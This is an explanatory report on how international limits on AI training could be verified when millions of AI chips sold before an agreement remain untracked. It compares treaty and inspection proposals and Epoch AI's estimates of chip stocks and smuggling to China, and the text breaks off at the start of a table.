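# Existing AI chip stockpiles and the verification of international limits on AI training

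## Why chips made before an agreement are hard to verify

Under an international limit on AI training, states would agree not to train AI systems with more than a set amount of computation, or to do so only with permission. Each state would need to verify that the others were complying, mostly by looking for violations. Training at that scale runs on specialised chips, so most verification schemes start with who owns the chips, where they are and what they are doing. Factories have already shipped millions of these chips, and few can provide an outsider with proof of how they are used. Chips that left the factory before an agreement took effect, called legacy chips, are harder to verify than chips made later.

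### AI chips and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Current AI systems are built on neural networks. A neural network is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training finds good values for them. The chips run a batch of data, such as text, through the network, measure how far the output is from the desired one, work out which way each weight should move to reduce the error, and shift all the weights slightly in that direction. They then repeat the process with the next batch. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring training, describes runs of thousands or millions of these updates on hundreds or thousands of chips over weeks or months.

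The chips have to work together because the weights of a large network do not fit in the memory of any one of them. Developers split the weights among the chips, which then exchange results at every update. Large-scale training therefore uses data-centre chips with fast links between them, and Shavit's scheme leaves out gaming processors such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 because their links are slower.

Two units measure all this, and their names are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single sum or product of two numbers with a decimal point. Total FLOP measures the work that goes into a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. The first follows from the second:

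training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

Shavit puts the training of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,640 days of work for a single H100 at full speed. A hundred H100s would need a little over five weeks, and longer in practice, because chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data.

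Chips differ in speed, so comparing stockpiles requires a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets this unit at 989 trillion FLOP per second, the speed of one H100 on 16-bit numbers. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100. Because chips run faster on coarser numbers, the draft counts the FLOP of a training run either as 16-bit equivalents or as raw operations, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot shrink the count by switching to an 8-bit format. The unit ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect what a set of chips can train. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think operations per second matter most.

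### Why proposals count computation

Governments would like to limit dangerous capability, but nobody can measure it in advance. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) targeted large training runs partly because they saw no clear way to sort future AI development into dangerous and safe. MIRI's *Summary* of that study describes training compute as an imperfect but useful proxy, because the most capable systems tend to have the largest training runs.

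Computation also leaves physical traces. A frontier training run needs thousands of expensive chips, a building, and a lot of electricity, while a better algorithm can cross a border in an email. Shavit points out that an inspector could not tell from the hardware alone whether a model being trained was harmful, because harmful and harmless training runs use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges make fuel for reactors or for bombs depending on how long they run and how they are configured. A limit on the amount of computation gives inspectors something to check without having to judge anyone's purpose. Proposed thresholds for an illegal run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

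Training computation becomes a less reliable proxy for capability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, matching today's result in three years would take about a twenty-seventh of the FLOP. A stockpile of old chips that is too small to be a concern when an agreement begins could therefore become large enough later, even if no chips are added.

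### Locating chips, tracking chips, checking their use

Verifying a training limit involves three jobs: locating the chips that already exist, tracking new chips from the factory into a monitored building, and checking what the known chips are doing. Scher and colleagues organise their draft around this division. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals from the Existential Risk Observatory, turns it into a test, in which locating succeeds only if no facility large enough to break the agreement remains unknown. The comparison found that the proposals concentrate on checking use and give less attention to the other two jobs.

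Tracking new chips looks manageable because so few places make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants for the most advanced ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside it, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Shavit sketches a scheme in which observers would count wafers as they leave the plant, follow them through cutting and packaging, and hold whoever last had them responsible for anything that went missing. When a chip reached its buyer, its serial number would go into a chip registry, a maintained record of each chip's owner and location. If the tracking failed, states could stop production until it worked, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat this fallback as what makes tracking solvable today.

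Chips made before an agreement came from the same factories as later ones, but no observers were monitoring what left. They have since passed to cloud companies, universities, governments, resellers and, in some cases, smugglers. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. In early 2023, Shavit wrote that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold and that governments might never locate some of them. By late 2024, Scher and Thiergart put the number in the millions and knew of no central tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten's 2026 count is 20.2 million. Missing chips are also hard to detect, because from a distance they look much like other computer parts, and in a warehouse they draw no power and give off no heat.

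States have to locate chips only because some were made before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if tracking works from the first day of an agreement, states need to search for hidden chips only once, at entry. But any chip that this search misses stays outside the tracking system for as long as the chip runs.

Researchers disagree about whether chips made before an agreement will matter less as newer, faster chips outnumber them. Shavit expected their importance to decline gradually, but accepted that unmonitored chips would limit how small a training run inspectors could reliably detect. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. If 100,000 chips stay hidden while the monitored stock grows from 10 million to 100 million, the hidden share drops from about 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent,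 but the hidden chips can still carry out every training run they could before.

I would put the disagreement down to different ideas of what the limit is for.

Shavit is most concerned with frontier training runs, which need ever more chips, so old hardware eventually becomes inadequate for them. Scher and colleagues instead want to keep the whole world below a fixed level of capability, and old chips remain just as useful for exceeding that level. They become more useful as algorithms improve, which is one reason their draft also restricts research.

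### Declared chips that prove nothing, and chips that nobody declared

An agreement would probably begin with a baseline declaration, in which each state lists the AI chips on its territory with their type, number, owner and location. Verification could still fail for legacy chips, because inspectors may be unable to tell what a declared chip has been used for, and they would not know about chips left off the list by mistake or on purpose.

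Shavit's inspection scheme makes the difference exact. Under it, each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips for fingerprints from a forbidden run. Suppose a state has declared C chips and used n of them in such a run. In a simplified form of Shavit's formula, which assumes that every chip in the run holds usable evidence, inspectors who examine s chips catch at least one with probability

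1 − (1 − n/C)^s

If 5,000 of 100,000 declared chips took part in a prohibited training run, inspecting 45 chips at random would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for training runs of around 10^25 FLOP, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had for nuclear sites in 2021.

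Inspectors can't assume that a declared legacy chip will give them trustworthy evidence, even if they find it in the right rack with the right serial number. Many older chips lack the security features that the fingerprinting depends on, and newer ones are only somewhat better. The H100 contains a private key, a secret number that the chip can use to sign messages and prove that they came from it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the key would stay secret if a capable state attacked the chip, and anyone who extracted it could forge the chip's reports.

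If none of the chips used in a forbidden training run are on the declared list, inspectors have no chance of detecting the run by examining declared chips, however many they examine.

Declared and undeclared chips also require different remedies. For declared chips, crude measures already exist: inspectors can stay on site, install cameras, or, as a last resort, cut the power to the building. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power as reliable even where every subtler method leaves doubt. These measures are intrusive and can prevent the chips from being used. Governance hardware, meaning tamper-resistant features that let an outsider check or restrict a chip, could reduce both problems if engineers can add it to chips already in service. It does not help with undeclared chips, because a technician needs access to a chip to install it. Software updates do not solve the problem either,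 because, as Scher and colleagues point out, an owner can decline to install them.

Suspicion of undeclared chips can also do harm even if there are none. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A state that has declared all its chips has no direct way to prove that it has no others. The best available substitute is to take the number of chips that factories have produced and subtract those that inspectors have verified as declared or destroyed. The remainder does not distinguish hidden chips from chips that burned out and were scrapped without a record. Scher and colleagues would therefore have inspectors treat a broken chip as a working one until they have certified its destruction.

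### Where diplomacy stands

The legacy stock grows with every chip sold before an agreement takes effect, and in early December 2026 no international limit on AI training was in force. The United States and China had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned at those talks that regulation could hamper innovation. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to reach a deal on AI in 2027, according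 to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

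## What treaty proposals would do with existing chips

Several groups of researchers have designed verification systems for a limit on AI training, though no government has adopted one. Most of the designs combine a list of chips, inspections and some way of checking what the chips compute. The researchers differ in how they treat chips that already exist when the agreement starts. Some assume a complete list of these chips will be available, while others plan a count and accept that it will miss some. Scher and colleagues go furthest and set deadlines for finding every group of chips above a small size.

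### Registers that need a complete starting list

In Shavit's scheme, inspectors check chips at random, and they can draw a fair sample only from a complete list of what a company or state owns. Shavit therefore calls for a directory of chip owners, and for confidence that nobody holds a secret stockpile outside it. A consortium of governments would run the directory, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites for its members. Owners would report resales and damaged chips. Inspectors would check the entries during their ordinary random visits, and if an owner reported losing many chips at once, governments could investigate whether the loss was real. Private individuals could stay outside the directory as long as they held only a small fraction of the chips.

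Monitoring a production line counts only the chips made after monitoring begins. For chips already sold, the directory requires an assurance that there are no secret stockpiles, which Shavit doubts anyone can give. Shavit accepts that inspectors could miss training runs small enough to use only hidden chips. How large those runs could be depends on the size of the hidden stock, which inspectors cannot learn from the directory.

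Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) works out the accounting in more detail, mainly with methods from nuclear inspection. Baker presents the design to show that such accounting could work, but does not recommend it. Under the hypothetical treaty, states would tell an international organisation the location, technical specification and serial number of every cutting-edge AI chip, and declare the machines that make the chips. They would keep data-centre chips in declared kinds of place, such as data centres and warehouses, except during brief transport. Every chip would also need certain built-in features. Inspectors would look for two violations: holding many chips at undeclared locations, and holding many chips without the required features.

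Baker describes the ways a state could get chips to undeclared locations. It could understate a factory's output, hide extra machines inside a declared factory, build a secret factory, or divert chips from a data centre, a lorry or a plant that is supposed to destroy them. Baker pairs each route with checks. To guard against diversion from a data centre, for instance, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask the operator to show them those chips, while cameras recorded activity at the site.

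Other checks would aim to find chips that were already hidden. Satellite images and purchases of data-centre equipment could point to a secret building, which inspectors could then demand to visit. Inside a declared data centre, an operator might mix extra chips in with the declared ones, put them in a room that supposedly contains none, or move them between rooms ahead of the inspectors. Baker would have inspectors count the chips in the server rooms, compare the building with its declared layout and watch the exits during a visit.

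Baker counts at least five layers of defence against chips at undeclared locations: two against getting chips there, two against storing or using them there, and informants. The count depends on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that any such chip was either made in secret or moved from a declared location. A chip that a factory sold openly in 2024, and that its owner's government left off the first declaration, was neither. The checks on production and movement would miss it, leaving three of the five layers.

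Few of the legacy chips that a state declares would have the built-in features the rule requires, so their owners would be in breach on the first day unless the agreement exempted the chips or funded refitting them.

### Counting what factories have already sold

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, treat existing chips as a separate problem. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a security processor enclosed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed, or block forbidden work. Even if every new data-centre chip had one from some date onwards, owners would still have many recent chips without it.

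Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, which officials would compile from chip makers' records and any existing government registries. Some of the chips would then "hopefully" go back for refitting, though Aarne and Petrie don't say what fraction. They would set the size threshold for registration quite low, because an extra entry adds little burden and governments could extend oversight to known owners if old chips turned out to be more dangerous than expected. Inspectors would visit registered chips at random to confirm that the registered owner still controlled them and had not built them into a powerful unregistered cluster. They would also visit data centres at random to look for unregistered clusters.

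Aarne and Petrie expect the census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of these chips in a limited number of large data centres, and export controls already oblige those companies to keep records. They do not expect it to be complete, because a government may press its companies to falsify their records, and nobody could conclusively prove that a state had no secret data centre. They claim that the unaccounted computing power could fall to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as gaming processors, which they would probably leave unregulated.

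They give no figures to support that comparison. Aarne and Petrie consider gaming processors a tolerable risk because ordinary buyers hold them in small numbers, and because anyone who bought up a large share would attract attention. Neither reason applies to a hidden stock of data-centre chips. Those chips may already sit in one building under one owner, with fast links between them, and the owner may have bought them years before anyone was monitoring purchases. The same amount of computing power could therefore pose quite different risks in the two cases.

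Aarne and Petrie think that developers with more computing power will stay ahead of those with less, and can use their more capable systems to build defences. If so, an agreement would need to govern only the most capable systems at any given time, and a small remainder of old chips would not matter much. The argument does not apply to an agreement that sets a fixed ceiling on capability.

In a later, broader study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and three colleagues (2025) also focus on the frontier. They cover only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and they doubt that verification could hold back a particular level of capability indefinitely. They divide verification into checking the uses of AI chips that owners declare and checking that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use could take place on a cluster that inspectors know about or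 on one that nobody declared. Ruling out undeclared clusters is a separate subgoal, labelled 2.B, which covers clusters hidden inside known data centres, standalone clusters and large scattered collections of chips.

Baker and colleagues stress that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, since a state will cheat where it is least likely to be caught. They add that a state could combine a small hidden cluster with a little undeclared work on declared chips, keeping each below the limit while the total exceeds it. They therefore suggest a lower limit for each subgoal, for example half the overall figure.

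Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people, each meant to be able to verify compliance alone. To rule out hidden clusters, the hardware layers use either a chain of custody or locked hardware. With a chain of custody, inspectors check the owner and location of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Locked hardware cannot run forbidden work, wherever it is. Both methods start at the factory. Baker and colleagues call existing chips a challenge for the chain of custody, but say the owners and locations of "perhaps many" could be verified after the fact. Even if new chips were locked, governments might still have to find older clusters by other means.

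For an old chip that nobody declared, only three of the six layers therefore remain, and all three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared clusters as only a supplement, partly because another source has to identify a suspect site before anyone can inspect it.

Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify some agreements using existing hardware, such as one to pool resources for a shared project. They say states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, which include training limits, but could after about five years of serious effort. One route they describe is to install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and set up a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where the two sides can run tests on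 confidential material.

One of Harack and colleagues' deliberately pessimistic assumptions is that developers will be able to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency, so an agreement has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. If they are right, technicians would have to install the verification hardware in many more buildings, and scattered holdings of old chips that Aarne and Petrie could treat as marginal would become significant.

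### Deadlines for every cluster above 16 chips

Scher and colleagues base their plan for existing chips on a proposed halt to the development of more capable general AI, which could last decades. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. They reject voluntary registration because some owners would refuse and rival states would distrust each other's figures. They would instead consolidate chips in declared buildings that inspectors can monitor. They see destroying the stock as the only feasible alternative today, because current chips have so little built-in security.

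The plan applies to what it calls a covered chip cluster, any set of AI chips with more combined speed or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. A cluster of that size would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Other proposals set much higher thresholds. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's tabulation, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, would regulate clusters above 10^17 FLOP per second, or roughly 100 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* starts at ten times that. A lower threshold brings many more owners and buildings into the first declaration.

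Scher and colleagues assume that before the agreement takes effect, governments will track domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and prepare secure buildings for chips that have to move. Governments would then consolidate the chips in stages.

| Deadline | Clusters to be under monitoring, in H100-equivalents | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 | Officials and foreign inspectors go to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips. Most sites keep running. |
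| Day 10 | Over 1,000 | Investigators trace server sales, interview data-centre builders and maintenance staff, and visit sites with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters. |
| Day 100 | Over 100 | Owners move clusters below 1,000 into secured buildings, and inspectors accompany the major transfers. |
| Year 2 | 16 to 100 | Domestic authorities track down the remaining small clusters, while foreign inspectors concentrate on possible secret state projects. |

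Inspectors would register the largest clusters first because those could reach a forbidden total of training compute soonest and are the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues model cluster sizes with a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips. On that model, inspectors would register most of the chips within days, but registering most of the clusters would take much longer.

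Private owners could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are and accept monitoring, while owners of small clusters would move them to a larger, monitored building and use them remotely. To encourage owners to comply, governments could buy chips or subsidise electricity for those who house them in a monitored building. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them for a hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues rate such programmes very useful for collecting domestic clusters of 100 chips or fewer, but only somewhat useful for verifying what another state has done. Money can persuade a small company to hand over its chips, but is unlikely to persuade a government that has hidden them.

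Verification between states would rely more on sales records. Governments would collect several years of records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, then check the buyers against the declarations. Foreign inspectors could check a sample rather than everything. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified government project probably got its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

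The draft by Scher and colleagues sets inconsistent deadlines. The treaty text gives states 120 days to locate, list and consolidate every covered cluster, but the appendix on locating chips allows two years for the smallest clusters. The two are partly compatible, because under the appendix owners report all covered clusters to their own governments by day 100, and the remaining time is for finding the ones they failed to report. But a state cannot have consolidated every cluster by day 120 if its officials are still searching for some a year later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a phased schedule also gives a dishonest state longer to hide chips, and they describe the numbers in their draft as best guesses.

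### Whether the proposals neglect hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten criticize existing proposals for giving less attention to hidden chips, a claim that can be checked against their tables. They compared eight proposals, including those of Scher and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues. They sorted the measures into 15 kinds for monitoring declared chips, 11 for controlling new ones and 8 for finding hidden ones, and marked which kinds each proposal included.

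On average, measures for finding hidden chips appear in about as many proposals as measures for monitoring declared chips. Both groups have 47 per cent of the marks their tables could hold, compared with 39 per cent for measures controlling new chips. The raw totals support the complaint, with 56 marks for monitoring, 34 for new chips and 30 for detection, but they depend partly on how many rows each table has, and so on how finely Koopmanschap and Barten divided the measures.

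Six of the eight proposals include at least one way of finding hidden chips, and all six include satellite surveillance. The exceptions are Aguirre's plan and a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and co-authors. This count is slightly low because Koopmanschap and Barten list challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspect site at another state's demand, under the monitoring of declared chips. Baker would use these inspections to investigate undeclared sites, and if the tables counted them as a way of finding hidden chips, only Aguirre's plan would have none. The detection table also omits sales records, which Koopmanschap and Barten discuss elsewhere as a way of locating chips and which are central to the consolidation plan.

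A mark shows only that a proposal mentions a measure. Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that researchers have not examined how small a forbidden facility must be for these measures to stop working is better supported. Aarne and Petrie assert that the unaccounted remainder can be made small but do not estimate its size, and Baker and colleagues limit their study to thousands of chips.

The proposals mention hidden chips about as often as the monitoring of known ones, but discuss them in less depth. The exception is the draft by Scher and colleagues, who rate eleven detection methods at cluster sizes from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16. They rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful at 10,000, somewhat useful at 1,000 and not useful at 100. These ratings are judgements, without supporting tests or error rates.

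Because progress on detection may be harder than on the other problems, Koopmanschap and Barten do not conclude that research should concentrate on it. They also do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. That omission is serious for legacy chips because the state that writes the initial declaration has a reason to leave chips off it.

### What a baseline declaration should list

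The proposals overlap in what a first declaration would contain. Scher and colleagues would require the location, type and quantity of chips in each covered cluster, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available", and the links between the chips, updated at least every 90 days. Shavit's directory would also list each chip's owner. Baker would add technical specifications and the function of each room in a declared building, so that inspectors know which rooms should contain no chips. Baker and colleagues also want owners of large clusters to declare what they use them for.

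The list should also include chips in storage or in transit, and broken chips that nobody has certified as destroyed. A useful declaration would include the number of chips the state had exported, scrapped or lost before the agreement. Without those numbers, inspectors could not explain the gap between chips produced and chips declared.

An enemy could also use a list of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues consider that risk manageable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They consider information about how the chips are used far more sensitive, because it includes the weights and training code that developers most want to protect.

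| Entry | How an inspector could check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Visit the site | Sites missing from the list |
| Number and type | Count the chips in server rooms and examine a sample | Chips in rooms that supposedly hold none |
| Serial number | Choose numbers at random and ask to see those chips | Old chips without a secure identifier |
| Links between chips | Examine the cables and switches | Rewiring between visits |
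| Owner | Compare with sales records and confirm who controls the chips | Front companies and falsified records |
| Current use | Keep inspectors or monitoring devices on site | How well such devices work on older chips |
| Use before the agreement | Ask for the operator's logs | Almost everything, since few old chips keep tamper-resistant records |
| Chips exported earlier | Look for them in the importing state's declaration | Exports to states outside the agreement |
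| Chips scrapped or lost earlier | Ask for disposal records | Whether the chips still exist |

Inspectors can check the physical entries well for chips on the list, but they need sales records to judge whether the list is complete. Suppose the records show that companies in a state bought 100,000 chips, and its government wants to keep 2,000 of them at a secret site. If it declares 98,000, the total falls short of the records. If it declares all 100,000, 2,000 of the entries will be for chips that are not at their declared locations. Inspectors who ask to see the chips for 114 randomly chosen entries have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those.

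That leaves the government two ways to avoid detection. It can claim that the 2,000 chips failed and were scrapped before the agreement began, when nobody was issuing certificates of destruction. Or it can build the secret site with chips that the records never linked to the government, such as smuggled ones.

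## What sales and ownership records show

Sales records can expose a false declaration only if someone knows how many chips exist and who bought them. Chip makers seldom publish this information, so outside researchers estimate it. The fullest public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten took their count of existing chips from Epoch AI.

### Turning revenue into a number of chips

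Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public database of how many AI chips the largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have sold or shipped. Nvidia sells the most and discloses the most. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database, the estimate starts from the revenue that Nvidia reports every quarter for computing products. Epoch AI splits it among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides by an average price:

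chips of one model = computing revenue × that model's share ÷ average price

Estimates of chip sales based on Nvidia's revenue are uncertain mainly because Nvidia rarely states its prices. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 sold for between $27,000 and $35,000 in 2023, so a billion dollars of sales would mean about 29,000 to 37,000 chips. Some of the revenue also comes from complete servers, so dividing all of it by the price of a bare chip would give too many chips. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for this.

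Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allow a rare check on Epoch AI's model. Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is 8 per cent more Hoppers and 15 per cent fewer Blackwells. The combined totals, 7 million and 6.84 million, are within about 2 per cent of each other, partly by luck, since the two differences run in opposite directions. They don't cancel in computing power, because a Blackwell counts as roughly two and a half H100s. If Huang's round numbers are right, the model could be short by about 850,000 H100-equivalents. The shortfall would be smaller if many of the missing Blackwells were the slower, cheaper versions, which Epoch AI considers possible.

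Estimates for the other designers rest on less evidence. Google has its TPUs made through Broadcom, an American chip company, so Epoch AI calculates the number of TPUs from Broadcom's revenue and profit margin and an estimate of what each TPU costs to produce. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. It has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon, which rely mainly on one disclosure by the company, along with evidence from large data centres.

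Component supply offers a separate check on estimates of chip sales. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components lists the three it tracks: advanced logic wafers, the packaging wafers on which TSMC joins processors to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory. Each chip model needs a known amount of all three, so Epoch AI can calculate how much its estimated chip sales would have consumed. Its *AI chip components documentation* explains that it compares this with analysts' estimates of what suppliers produced. If the chips would have needed more packaging than TSMC made, the sales estimate is too high. Both sides of the comparison are still estimates, because the suppliers don't publish complete figures either.

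For most entries in the sales database, the top of Epoch AI's 90 per cent range is about twice the bottom. The range for a world total should be narrower because some errors cancel when the entries are added, though an error in a price that affects many quarters would not.

### What the 20.2 million counts

In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which launched the database in January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten later used Epoch AI's data on chip owners to arrive at a total of 20.2 million.

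| Holder | Koopmanschap and Barten's figure | Share | What other evidence changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | 78% | The split among companies comes mostly from estimated shares of revenue |
| Chinese owners | 1.12 million | 6% | Smuggled chips could add several hundred thousand |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 17% | May include about 1 million counted twice |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China bought 1,495,352 Nvidia H20 chips before American export controls stopped the sales in April 2025. That is more than the 1.12 million units in the row for China. But Nvidia had made the H20 slower to comply with the controls, so those chips come to only 223,658 H100-equivalents, well within the 1.12 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog*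 also supports this reading. It reports that an error of about 1 million H100-equivalents amounted to around 5 per cent of the total, which implies a total of around 20 million.

The distinction matters because inspectors have to count physical chips. A million missing H100-equivalents could be 400,000 Blackwells or 6.7 million H20s, and the Blackwells would be much easier to hide. The unit also ignores memory, so it understates the H20's usefulness. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 may be better than an H100 at running a finished AI model for users.

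The error noted in the changelog was that Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips when it calculated the "Other" category. It corrected this on 15 April 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten give no date for the figures they used, so their 3.36 million for the category may include the error. If it does, correcting it would reduce the category to about 2.4 million and the world total to about 19.2 million.

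Both totals are out of date because they describe roughly the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity has since been growing by a factor of 2.6 a year. As of December 2026 the stock has probably more than doubled, so the same percentage error represents more than twice as much hardware.

### The unaccounted remainder

Any error in the production total carries over into the remainder that inspectors would calculate from it:

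unaccounted remainder = chips produced − chips verified as declared − chips verified as destroyed

Suppose that factories made 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and that inspectors have verified 19.3 million as declared and 0.5 million as destroyed. That leaves 400,000 unaccounted for. If the production figure could be wrong by 2 per cent in either direction, which is also about 400,000, the true number unaccounted for could be anywhere from zero to about 800,000. The records would then be consistent with both no hidden chips and a very large hidden stock.

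The error can also hide chips completely. If factories had really made 20.6 million chips, a state could hide 400,000 and inspectors would calculate that none were missing. For comparison, xAI, which develops the Grok models, owned roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A cluster of 400,000 could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft within hours.

An error of only 2 per cent is optimistic for anyone working from public information. Epoch AI's model missed Huang's figures for single generations of chip by 8 and 15 per cent, and the Oracle mistake alone amounted to 5 per cent. Inspectors with access to the makers' shipping ledgers and TSMC's production records should do much better, which is the strongest reason for a treaty to require that access.

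Some errors would remain even with good recent ledgers. Epoch AI's coverage begins in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, and leaving out earlier chips makes the remainder too small. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, which can make the remainder too large. Its figures exclude unsold stock in the makers' warehouses, where a government could find new chips that have no buyer on record.

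The worldwide calculation does not show which state holds the missing chips. A calculation for one country replaces global production with domestic production plus imports minus exports. Each of these figures has its own errors, and the importing country's records do not include smuggled chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate, by judgement rather than calculation, that "on the order of a million" of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner would remain unaccounted for after more thorough tracing. They also treat this figure as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but that would be right only if chips with known owners could not be in a hidden cluster. They could be, because knowing who owns a chip does not tell an inspector where it is.

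### Knowing the owner without knowing the building

According to its *Methodology* for the ownership data, Epoch AI estimated who owns the 15.7 million chips largely from shares of revenue, without tracking the chips to their buyers. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre sales. Analysts broke that half down for 2024, estimating that Microsoft accounted for roughly 21 per cent of all data-centre revenue, Meta for 11 per cent, and Amazon and Google for 8 per cent each. Epoch AI then adjusted the shares for 2025 using the companies' reported capital spending, and put whatever it could not assign into "Other".

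Estimates of one buyer's chips can differ by more than the number in a large cluster. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year. The research firm Omdia later estimated that Meta bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it met its target, so the other 116,000 chips may have gone to Meta or another buyer, or may never have been sold.

Even when the recorded owner is correct, someone else may be using the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, so most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use appear under Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Some data centres have joint owners. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and the database does not record which country a chip is in.

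Far fewer chips have a known location than a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, working from permits, company documents and satellite images, has identified the buildings that house 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. A wider search could find more, because the project looked only for very large sites. Customs data can suggest which country the rest are in. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

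Ownership is about as concentrated as Aarne and Petrie's census proposal assumes. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Inspecting these companies' sites would reveal much less about other states' holdings.

Comparing a company's purchases with the chips at its sites can reveal a gap, as it did for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other roughly 50,000 might have been in storage, awaiting installation, or sent to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which collects the evidence on smuggling, allows for the possibility that none went to China.

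### How many chips smugglers took to China

Scher and colleagues' draft gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s, which agrees fairly well with newer and more detailed work. In a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria extended their work to 2025.

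| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
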